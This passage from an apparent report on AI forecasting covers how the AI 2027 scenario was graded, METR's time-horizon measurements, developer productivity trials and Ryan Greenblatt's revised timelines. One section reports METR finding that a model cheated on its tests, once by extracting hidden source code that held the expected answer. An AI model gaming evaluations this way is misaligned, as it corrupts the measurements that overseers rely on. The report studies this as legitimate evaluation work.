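| 58% (lowest average over categories) | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 65% (the headline figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% (mean over single predictions) | Mid-2027 | Late 2028 |
| 84% (median over single predictions) | Spring 2027 | Mid-2028 |

All four rows use the same 15 results, but the start of takeoff differs by almost a year between the first and the last. The date also depends on which point in the story the calculation uses for full coding automation. It uses the beginning of 2027. Using March instead, when the superhuman coder appears, would add about three months at a pace of 65%.

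Lifland and Kokotajlo then adjusted for training compute and the number of human researchers, which they expected to grow more slowly in the coming years than in 2025. They set their AI Futures Model so that takeoff would follow the 65% schedule if neither slowed down, then restored the expected slowdowns. This delayed the start of takeoff by about half a year, to mid-2028, and the end by about a year, to mid-2030. The end moved more because the effect of slower growth had more time to accumulate. The model leaves out any speed-up from AIs improving computer hardware, which would shorten the takeoff.

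Both ranges depend on the 2025 pace lasting. At the end of 2025 the world was only about three months behind the scenario, and takeoff would have begun in spring 2027 if the pace had then returned to normal.

The calculation also stretches the extrapolated trends of 2025 and 2026 by the same factor as the acceleration of 2027, when AIs take over the research. The grades for 2025 are evidence about the trends, but they provide very little evidence about how strong that acceleration will be. Takeoff could begin on the 65% schedule and last many years if the acceleration is weak, or start late and still finish quickly if it is strong. Kokotajlo's own forecast at the time had a late start and a quick finish, with full coding automation in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later.

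### The regrading of August 2026

In its August update, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, again depending on the measures and the averaging method. It calculated that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% and in early 2028 at 60%. Kokotajlo gave the exercise little weight in his own forecast, moving his Automated Coder date one month earlier because of it.

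Taken at face value, the two gradings suggest that progress sped up. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the world covered about six months of the scenario in the first nine months. If the pace averaged 75% over the first 16 months, the world had covered 12 months of the scenario by August 2026. It would then have covered about six of those in the last seven months, a pace of nearly 90% in 2026.

But the list of predictions had changed. The project dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and those about computing power for late 2025. It also skipped the prediction about the leading Chinese company's computing power, for lack of data, and began to estimate the research speed-up separately for public and internal AI models. Dropping the SWE-bench miss would raise the average, while dropping the computing-power predictions probably lowered it. Removing old items makes sense for measuring current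 speed, but the new figure can't be compared with the old one. Regrading with the February list would have shown how much of the rise came from events rather than from changes to the list.

The authors said their biggest error was on public salience, a survey measure of how much attention people pay to AI, which did not increase. They wondered whether they had chosen a poor measure, since AI seemed much more salient to them than a year before. But people who work on AI all day are badly placed to judge public attention, so the survey deserves more trust than their impression. Public attention also has no obvious bearing on when AI can automate coding. A forecaster who only wants a date could leave it out, which would raise the estimated pace of progress.

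The scenario's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The authors thought the section on early 2026, about coding automation, was very accurate. The next section was less accurate. It has China's government merging the country's AI projects and concentrating computing power on them, and the authors had seen no sign of that. It also gives OpenBrain security good enough to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, which they thought neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had achieved. The gap between the best Chinese and American models was about seven months on the ECI, close to the scenario's six. Little of this affects the speed of AI progress, but it does affect whether events are still following the scenario.

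### Checks by outsiders

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outsider's post on the forum LessWrong that autumn, judged the scenario more favorably than Lifland and Kokotajlo later did. It found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September, late by "weeks, not months". It credited Claude Opus 4.1 with about 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo counted 74.5% for the same model. The higher score comes from letting the model make several attempts in parallel and choosing among them. Using that score, the gain was 8 of the 13 predicted points, or 0.6 of the predicted pace instead of 0.19. Commenters disagreed about whether such scores should count. They require more computing power, and the scenario's writers may not have had them in mind.

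The other test was OSWorld, which measures how well an AI operates a computer. The scenario predicted 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 62% in late September, and a few days later a system built on GPT-5 reached 70%, about the level of a skilled person. But the scenario's prediction was for the original test, and these scores came from a corrected version. The correction had raised one older model's score from 28% to 36% and lowered another's from 38% to 31%, so it is unclear whether the new version is easier.

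The post's verdict is closer to the official 65% than it seems, because a month is a long delay for a prediction made only a few months ahead. August begins four months after publication and ends five months after, and the good scores came after about six, so even if one accepts every score in the post, the pace was between 0.67 and 0.83 times the scenario's. The post's author defended the verdict in the comments by estimating that progress was about 25% slower than in the scenario, which would delay its most dramatic events from January to June 2027. Another commenter, using SWE-bench alone, calculated that progress was between 33% and 60% slower and thought the data implied 2029 or later.

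A third objection was that the test was too easy. The predictions for mid-2025 were not radical, and one commenter doubted that even a firm sceptic of the scenario would have expected a much larger error. If so, the results should hardly change anyone's forecast, whatever the grade.

*AI 2027 Tracker*, an independent log of 53 of the scenario's predictions, found that after a year, several of the risks seemed to be arriving before the capabilities that cause them in the story. Concerns about hacking and about security at AI companies had become concrete, while some capability milestones were late or unclear. Asked for examples under *Checking in on AI-2027*, the tracker's author said that 85% on SWE-bench Verified had arrived 10 to 12 months late, and that nobody had publicly demonstrated the 50% speed-up in AI research that the scenario predicts for early 2026. If the order of events has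 changed, stretching the whole timeline by one factor will give wrong dates for at least some of them.

### The authors as graders

Lifland and Kokotajlo had a stake in the result and made most of the choices that determined it, but several of those choices went against their interest. They preferred the averaging method that gave the lower pace, kept a harsh grade for the research speed-up, and reported the 0.66 alongside the 1.04. They could have published and defended a more flattering figure of 84%.

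The AI Futures Project was more lenient with the descriptions. It rated the story's account of AI agents as mostly accurate, including the prediction that agents would struggle to gain widespread use, which seems fair. But several other passages concern Agent-1, OpenBrain's internal model of late 2025. One reader of the grading pointed out that Agent-1 seemed to have an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month on the project's April 2025 graph, far beyond any real model. The reader asked how the predictions about it could then be mostly correct. Another reader objected to the claim that dangerous biological capabilities were "on track" because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels, arguing that the companies had done so as a precaution and had not shown that their models could get a novice all the way to a weapon. The project conceded that one passage, on how companies train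 models to follow a written specification, was already true when it was published.

They did mark some descriptions as wrong. They put the lead among the top American companies at zero to two months, rather than the three to nine months in the story. They had also predicted that AI models would no longer misbehave as wildly as in 2023 and 2024, and they named the "MechaHitler" episode, in which xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler, as a possible exception. They weren't sure it counted, because users had provoked some of it.

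Outside graders avoid the conflict of interest but have to guess what the authors meant, as the arguments over "August" and OSWorld show. Fixing the rules in advance would help with both problems, and the February grading did this in part. It listed markers for the end of 2026: a leading company with $55 billion in annualized revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, AI software research running at 1.9 times its normal speed, and the two figures for the time horizon. It did not fix the weights or the averaging method, and those choices accounted for the difference between 58% and 84% for 2025. Even with these markers, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it to be hard to tell with high confidence by the end of 2026 whether takeoff would begin in 2027.

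## When the time horizon was on track and the programmers' speed-up was not

By the end of 2025, the 80% time horizon had grown about as fast as the corrected curve for *AI 2027*, but AI was speeding up AI research far less than in the scenario. This shortfall was a reason to move the forecast date later, though a forecaster who trusted the horizon more could leave it alone. METR measures the horizon by letting an AI work alone on tidy test problems, while the speed-up depends on what happens when people use AI in their own work.

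### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's tests consist of about 230 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. A program can check each answer. According to METR's current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people whose times set the scale are professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they know little about the particular task beforehand, much like a new employee or a freelancer. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times.

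METR (2026) gives a formula for the curve that it fits to a model's results. It can be rewritten as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, that is three hours if β is 1, but only 45 minutes if β is 0.5.

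One curve has to fit tasks of all lengths, so failures on easy tasks can distort the result for hard ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. When METR recalculated as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the model's performance would have been better. The occasional failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. The recalculation also almost doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

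### Two revisions and a ceiling

METR plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. METR (2026) re-estimated the series in January with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Start of the fitted trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Time to grow from 5.3 to 2,000 hours at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 4.6 years |
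| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 3.1 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.1 years |

The last column starts from Claude Opus 4.5's 320-minute horizon and ends at one working year, the scenario's threshold for a superhuman coder. The forecast date varies by two and a half years depending on where the trend begins.

The two middle columns differ because METR changed its tasks, not because AI sped up. The new tasks lowered METR's time-horizon estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes, which made the trend line steeper. Estimated growth since 2024 rose from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold. The trend since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR reused the old values for the oldest models instead of retesting them.

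In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting software, which had penalised steep curves and so made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, which is only a month of progress at the post-2024 rate. Other choices matter more. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. The confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the result depends so much on which tasks METR happens to include. One of the original time-horizon paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), complained that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

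Even a perfectly measured trend could mislead, because equal ratios of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved steadily, the time horizon would seem to grow especially fast between two and 30 minutes. GPT-4 had a horizon of about three and a half minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet one of about an hour, so this effect may explain some of the speed of trends that start in 2023 or 2024.

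METR is also running out of hard tasks. The January suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, and since May METR has labelled values above 16 hours unreliable. An earlier LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the best 2025 models fell. The topics of those tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' horizon by training on similar problems, even by accident.

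In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
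| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest and lowest estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, which is over a year of progress even at the post-2024 rate. METR considered none of them robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. By mid-2026, forecasters could no longer use the horizon to tell whether the best models were on the scenario's schedule.

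### Timing programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR that measured the speed-up directly. The researchers recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers chose 246 real tasks from their own projects, which took two hours on average, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

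Developers took 19% longer when they were free to use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. That is a coding uplift of about 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. The developers' predictions correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were reasonable at estimating in general but misjudged the effect of AI.

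The trial had only 16 participants, too few to give a precise figure for programmers in general. It also tested AI in unusually difficult conditions, because the developers already knew their code well and the projects averaged over a million lines. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might still substantially speed up work on new, small projects or unfamiliar code.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

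| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 developers from the first trial | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

The change suggests progress, though both later estimates have confidence intervals that include zero effect, and METR thinks the estimates are probably too low. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier.

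Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. With AI, eight of them take nine hours each and the other two take one hour each. The true uplift is 100 ÷ 74, or 1.35. If the developer withholds the two tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures 80 ÷ 72, or 1.11. People will withhold more tasks as AI improves, so a rising uplift may not show up in this kind of trial.

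Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long the task had taken. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the same data, estimated speed-ups from 5% to 25% depending on the mix of tasks and developers. One estimate, based on assumptions chosen to favour a high speed-up, was 20%. But reweighting can't recover the tasks that nobody submitted, so the true figure could still be higher.

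### How both results can be true

In its *Research Update* (2025), METR investigated the conflict between benchmark and trial by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the same software projects to complete alone. The tasks had taken the project maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The model's code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, about what one would expect from a model with a 50% horizon of roughly an hour. The horizon was therefore a fair guide to how often the model could get the central logic right.

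But METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the results by hand and found none that a project could accept without further work. Most lacked adequate tests or documentation. Even the four that passed the automatic tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole job. Four is a small sample, and the estimates came from METR rather than the maintainers. Still, the review shows how an AI can pass a test but save its user little time.

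The time people spend instructing an AI and checking its work adds to the gap. Suppose a task takes a developer an hour, and explaining it to an AI and checking the result takes 20 minutes. Even a usable attempt may need repairs, and after an unusable one the developer still has to spend the full hour on the task.

| Chance that the attempt is usable | Repair time if usable | Average total time | Coding uplift |
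|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 minutes | 62.5 minutes | 0.96 |
| 90% | 25 minutes | 48.5 minutes | 1.24 |
| 90% | None | 26 minutes | 2.3 |

As in this invented example, a large gain in reliability can bring only a modest uplift until the quality of the finished work also improves. A low uplift in early 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it would stay low. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the two METR studies, Becker (2025) suggested as a possible explanation that AI might have to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without much checking. The trial did not measure such a threshold.

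The two studies also compared AI with different groups of people. METR's horizon uses the times of skilled newcomers, while the developers in the trial had often written much of the code themselves. A task that takes a newcomer two hours might take one of these developers 30 minutes, so an AI that matches the newcomer has much less time to save. Becker added that if an AI does one part of a job and a person has to do the next, the person may first have to work out what the AI did, so it can be quicker to do both parts by hand.

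METR's newer tests cover more work of this kind. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November 2026, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Much of the gap between how models perform on clean tests and on work that needs judgement evidently remained more than a year after the first trial.

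An Automated Coder would have to handle messy work too, so the speed-up is in principle the more relevant measure. But neither trial measured the speed-up at an AI company, where programmers may have better models and write more new code.

### Four tests of an indicator

An ideal indicator would be easy to measure and hard to game. Its link to the milestone would not change as AI improved, and forecasters would know its value at the milestone in advance. For the Automated Coder, every available indicator lacks at least one of these properties.

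| Indicator | Measurable? | Hard to game? | Stable link to the milestone? | Known value at the milestone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Partly: most tasks are private, but models cheat | Doubtful: clean tasks become a smaller part of the remaining problem | No: estimates differ enormously |
| ECI | Yes | Partly: a company would have to target many tests | Doubtful: it inherits the benchmarks' bias towards clean tasks | No |
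| Coding benchmarks | Yes, until they saturate | No: companies can train for them | Poor near the top of the scale | No: even 100% may fall short |
| Revenue | Yes, with gaps in disclosure | Fairly, though accounting and prices affect it | Doubtful: demand and available computing power also matter | Only as a guess |
| Coding uplift | Poorly | Fairly in a randomised trial, apart from selection | Good | Roughly |
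| Self-reported productivity | Easily | No | Good only if people's errors stay the same | Roughly, if the reports are accurate |

The time horizon's entry in the last column is the most problematic. Lifland estimates that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic estimates a month and a half, a difference of more than six doublings. At one doubling every four months, they would disagree by about 25 months on when it arrives, even if both accepted every METR measurement. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also raises the possibility that no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder.

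A score near the top of a benchmark is little evidence that a model is close to the milestone. In mid-2025 the best models scored 70% to 75% on SWE-bench Verified, but METR doubted that they could fully resolve 75% of real software changes. A model can go from 75% to 95% by learning to pass more tests without getting much better at what the tests leave out. The ECI's newer, harder benchmarks don't correct a bias that all of its benchmarks share.

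Revenue captures some of what benchmarks miss, because customers pay for work that is useful to them. In the August update, the AI Futures Project estimated that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about one year's gain. It expected slower growth from then on and used five- to sevenfold a year as its median for the current rate. At those rates, the leading company would reach ten times its current revenue in 14 to 17 months and a hundred times in 28 to 34 months. A tenfold error in guessing its revenue when an Automated Coder arrives therefore shifts the forecast date by a little over a year, or more if growth slows further. A company can also raise revenue by using more of its chips to serve customers and fewer for research, which might delay the Automated Coder.

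Self-reports are easy to collect frequently, and they can cover the AI companies themselves. But the developers in METR's first trial thought that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic employees, in informal polls in October 2026, estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR, which had spent weeks reviewing the company's internal data, called the answers very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into their answers, and a gain for one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

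### Extrapolating the speed-up

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project used three methods to date the Automated Coder, and gave coding uplift more weight than time horizon or revenue. It acknowledged that time horizon was easier to measure, but thought it had a much better idea of the uplift at the milestone than of the time horizon. Its full model gives a median uplift of 32 at that point. For a simpler calculation it used 20, because AIs can do coding tasks less efficiently than people and still be useful. If uplift doubles every five months, those two figures are only about three and a half months apart. The forecasters also expected uplift to follow an exponential trend more closely than time horizon does, so dates based on uplift would depend less on how sharply the trend accelerates.

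The simple calculation extrapolates uplift minus 1, which is the gain from AI:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift at the milestone − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Growing from 1 to 19 takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings, which is about 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026 puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

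| Current uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at the milestone | Doublings | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

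The starting values come from quite different evidence. An uplift of 1.2 is close to METR's result for the returning developers, and Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the result for the new ones, as roughly a lower bound. Anthropic's internal survey of April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4. The gap between the last two starting values is 31 months, so forecasts remain uncertain even with a better idea of the final value. Much of the uncertainty is now about the current uplift, and researchers can at least try to reduce it with better studies.

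The doubling time also rests largely on surveys. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The project thought that pace was unusual because Claude Mythos Preview, the new model behind the last survey, was above the long-term trend of Anthropic's own capability index. Dating the model to when the trend would have reached its level gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought uplift was growing more slowly.

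The project defends the surveys by arguing that a steady bias does not affect the growth rate. If employees always report twice the true value of uplift minus 1, the reported value doubles as fast as the true one. But employees may overstate more as their enthusiasm grows with each new model. Suppose they reported twice the true value in the first survey and four times the true value in the last. The true value would then have grown sixfold rather than the reported twelvefold, and the doubling time would be 4.9 months instead of 3.5, close to Kokotajlo's longer figure.

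The full AI Futures Model includes factors that this formula leaves out. Growth in uplift speeds up as AIs automate more coding tasks, while changes in computing power and the number of researchers can speed it up or slow it down. A forecaster who expects some types of coding to resist automation for years should put less trust in the straight extrapolation, because those tasks could hold uplift well below 20.

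### Choosing a measure before seeing the result

With so many indicators, a forecaster can usually find one that supports the date they already had in mind. The AI Futures Project invited this suspicion by giving uplift the most weight only months after the scenario had scored worst on a closely related measure. That score makes uplift an odd choice for anyone trying to make the scenario look good, but uplift is also the hardest indicator to measure, which leaves the most room for judgement. The forecasters guessed the inputs themselves and said they had tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had seen the simple model's output before choosing his uplift figures.

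Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because his estimates for uplift, revenue and time horizon all produced similar dates. That agreement deserves little extra weight, since he supplied the inputs to all three with the same general view of AI.

Critics of short timelines also have to choose their evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argued that both METR's trend and *AI 2027* greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He used internal data from OpenAI and Google, and found that the length of tasks AI completed inside OpenAI at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either forecast implied. Records of real work avoid overly clean tests, but four months is a short period, and companies decide what to publish. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, whose employees report some of the largest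 speed-ups, because the company had not released comparable figures.

One remedy is to name the measures in advance. The AI Futures Project's February 2026 grading listed uplift studies and surveys first among the indicators the project planned to follow that year. This answers the charge that the project turned to uplift only after seeing how 2026 went. But a reader of the grading had already warned that nearly all the evidence on uplift was subjective and that individual reports ranged from 30% to 700%.

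The February list did not specify how to combine trials with surveys, so it would have allowed a starting uplift of either 1.04 or 4. A stricter commitment would set out the group of programmers, how to measure the uplift and how much weight to give each study before the results came in. It would also state how far a given result would move the date.

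## Ryan Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt moved his AGI forecast later, even though METR's time horizon was growing faster than before. Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) explains the change and gives enough numbers for a reader to retrace most of it.

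By his count, the 50% time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer term. But at the start of the year he had thought a much larger jump was plausible. AI companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and several were attempting training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. If both efforts had gone well, models might have reached a horizon of eight hours by August and solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified.

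METR's original estimate for GPT-5 was 138 minutes. Extrapolating back from there at the 135-day rate gives about 45 minutes for the best model in January 2025.

| Pace from January 2025 | Doubling time | Horizon when GPT-5 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend | 210 days | 1.5 hours |
| Pace of 2024 | 185 days | 1.7 hours |
| Actual pace | 135 days | 2.3 hours |
| The jump Greenblatt thought plausible | 64 days | 8 hours |

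The result was well above the trend but far below the jump that much of Greenblatt's probability for an early date had depended on. He also suspected that a single model, OpenAI's o3, had caused the gain, and that growth since its release had been close to the historical average.

### Where the lost probability went

Greenblatt forecast when AI research and development (R&D) would be fully automated. He lowered his probability of this happening by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%.

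Greenblatt's odds of automation before 2029 fell from 0.33 to 0.18, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 0.53. That means he treated the evidence of 2025 as roughly half as probable if automation comes before 2029 as if it comes later. His odds for 2033 fell from 1 to 0.82, a ratio of 0.82.

| Full automation arrives | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | Change | Revised ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
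| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | −10 points | 0.6 |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 30% | +5 points | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | +5 points | 1.1 |

Greenblatt took ten points from the years before 2029 and moved half to 2029–2032 and half to later dates. His figure for 2033 fell from 50% to 45% entirely because he thought automation was less likely to arrive before 2029, not because he had come to doubt progress in the early 2030s. If automation did not arrive before 2029, he originally gave it a 33% chance of arriving in the next four years (25 points out of 75). After the revision, that chance was 35% (30 out of 85).

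The passing of time explains very little of the change. Even if he had given automation a 2% chance of arriving between January and August, its failure to arrive would have lowered his forecast from 25% to only 23.5%.

### From month-long tasks to automated research

Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days over the next two years, slower than in 2025 but faster than the long-run trend. At that rate, models would have a 50% horizon of two working weeks around the start of 2028.

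Greenblatt's main marker was 80% reliability on tasks that take a person a month. He calculated that reaching it by the start of 2028 would require a doubling every 96 days, which implies that about nine doublings remained. At 170 days each, those doublings would take a little over four years, until autumn 2029. At the 135-day pace of 2025, they would take ten months less.

Beyond that marker he thought the time horizon would no longer have a clear meaning, so the remaining steps rely on judgement. His median for going from month-long benchmark tasks to fully automated research engineering was about two years, even with AI speeding up the work. Automating the rest of AI R&D would then take between three months and a year and a half. Adding these steps to autumn 2029 gives a date between the beginning of 2032 and spring 2033.

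His 45% probability by the start of 2033 implies a median somewhat later than most of that range. The two are consistent because each step could take far longer than its median, and when several such steps follow one another, the median total time is longer than the sum of their medians.

Greenblatt's 15% for 2029 is harder to reconstruct. He gave about a 25% chance that AIs would be able to do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and thought that even then the remaining steps to full automation would probably take more than a year. Multiplying 25% by a chance below 50% gives less than 12.5%. The rest of his 15% must come from other routes, such as AIs reaching month-long tasks during 2028 and full automation a few months later, or from rounding.

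### Steady growth as evidence for 2033

Greenblatt also considered an argument for raising the 2033 figure. Before 2025, someone could reasonably have feared that progress would flatten soon after GPT-4. Another year of growth at or above the trend makes that less likely and gives more reason to trust extrapolating the trend, which leads to very capable AI by the early 2030s. Greenblatt called this argument reasonable, but he thought the missing jump outweighed it.

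He gave no calculation for that judgement. The following calculation is invented, with numbers chosen to reproduce his results, and shows what the judgement depends on. Suppose AI progress follows one of three paths.

| Path | Prior | Automation by 2029 | Automation by 2033 | Chance of a year like 2025 | Revised (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 25% | 80% | 95% | 0.15 | 11% |
| Steady growth | 45% | 10% | 50% | 0.5 | 64% |
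| Stall | 30% | 2% | 12% | 0.3 | 26% |

These numbers give automation a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033 before the evidence, and 15% and 45% after it. Steady growth became much more probable, as the counter-argument requires, but most of the added probability came from the jump path and little from the stall. The total for 2033 fell because the jump path nearly always leads to automation by then, while steady growth does so half the time.

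If a stalling field had only a 0.1 chance of producing a year like 2025, the probability of a stall would drop to 10% and the chance of automation by 2033 would rise to 52%. The counter-argument would then hold. The answer therefore depends on how strongly one good year counts against a coming stall, and Greenblatt had some reasons to think it counted for little. The o3 gain might have been a one-off. Reinforcement learning might bring diminishing returns unless companies also improved the underlying model, and larger initial training runs seemed to be helping less than they used to. He also expected growth in computing power to start slowing within about four years.

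### Two disagreements with Kokotajlo

Greenblatt named two main differences from Kokotajlo, who had shorter timelines. One was whether growth in the horizon would be strongly superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. Greenblatt gave a 10% or 15% chance that doublings would come, on average, twice as fast as he expected until models could do month-long tasks at 80% reliability. He thought Kokotajlo would say about 35%. At twice the expected speed, the nine doublings would end in autumn 2027 instead of autumn 2029.

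Greenblatt had doubts partly because a plain exponential still fitted the data well after many doublings. He also drew on a comparison with people. The skills needed for a week-long task are not enough for a project of several months, but someone who can handle a project of a few months has most of the skills needed for one of several years. If the horizon starts to grow faster than exponentially only once a worker has those general skills, this should happen at a few months, not at a day or a week. He expected AIs to reach that point later than people do.

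They also disagreed about the gap between month-long benchmark tasks and automated research engineering, which Kokotajlo thought was shorter than two years. More measurements of the time horizon could settle the argument about superexponential growth, but not the one about the length of this gap.

### GPT-5 as evidence

A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into one model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have had goals that didn't require releasing the most capable model possible, such as matching its competitors with the smallest model it could run, undercutting Anthropic on price, or avoiding alarming the public. Greenblatt replied that GPT-5's release had only prompted him to write up the year so far, and that most of his update did not come from that model.

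His earlier predictions support that reply. A few weeks before the release, he guessed that GPT-5 would have a horizon of 2.75 hours and said that more than six hours would be a large jump. The measured 2.3 hours fell short of his guess by about a quarter of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at his expected rate. By then he had lost some confidence in a jump because Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had disappointed him.

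The objection is stronger against the evidence as a whole, which consisted of released models. Another commenter at Redwood Research pointed out that OpenAI had announced an experimental model with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but did not plan to release anything at that level for many months. A constant delay between building a model and releasing it does not distort the growth rate, but if the delay is getting longer, public models will make progress look slower than it is.

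Other observers drew different conclusions from the same release. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford treated the model as a small step in intelligence. He noted that OpenAI's December 2024 demonstration of o3 had raised expectations so high that even the released o3 did not meet them, so some of the disappointment in 2025 was due to those expectations. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, the blogger Zvi (2025) rejected the idea that progress had stalled. One commenter agreed that progress was rapid but was more certain than ever that language models would not scale to AGI.

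80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a broader swing, from short timelines after o1 and o3 to scepticism during 2025 and back to short timelines in early 2026. Greenblatt's revision was mild by comparison, since he still thought full automation by 2033 had an almost even chance.

### The reversal of 2026

Greenblatt was still relying on the trend that autumn. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He wrote that extrapolating the trend gave a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026.

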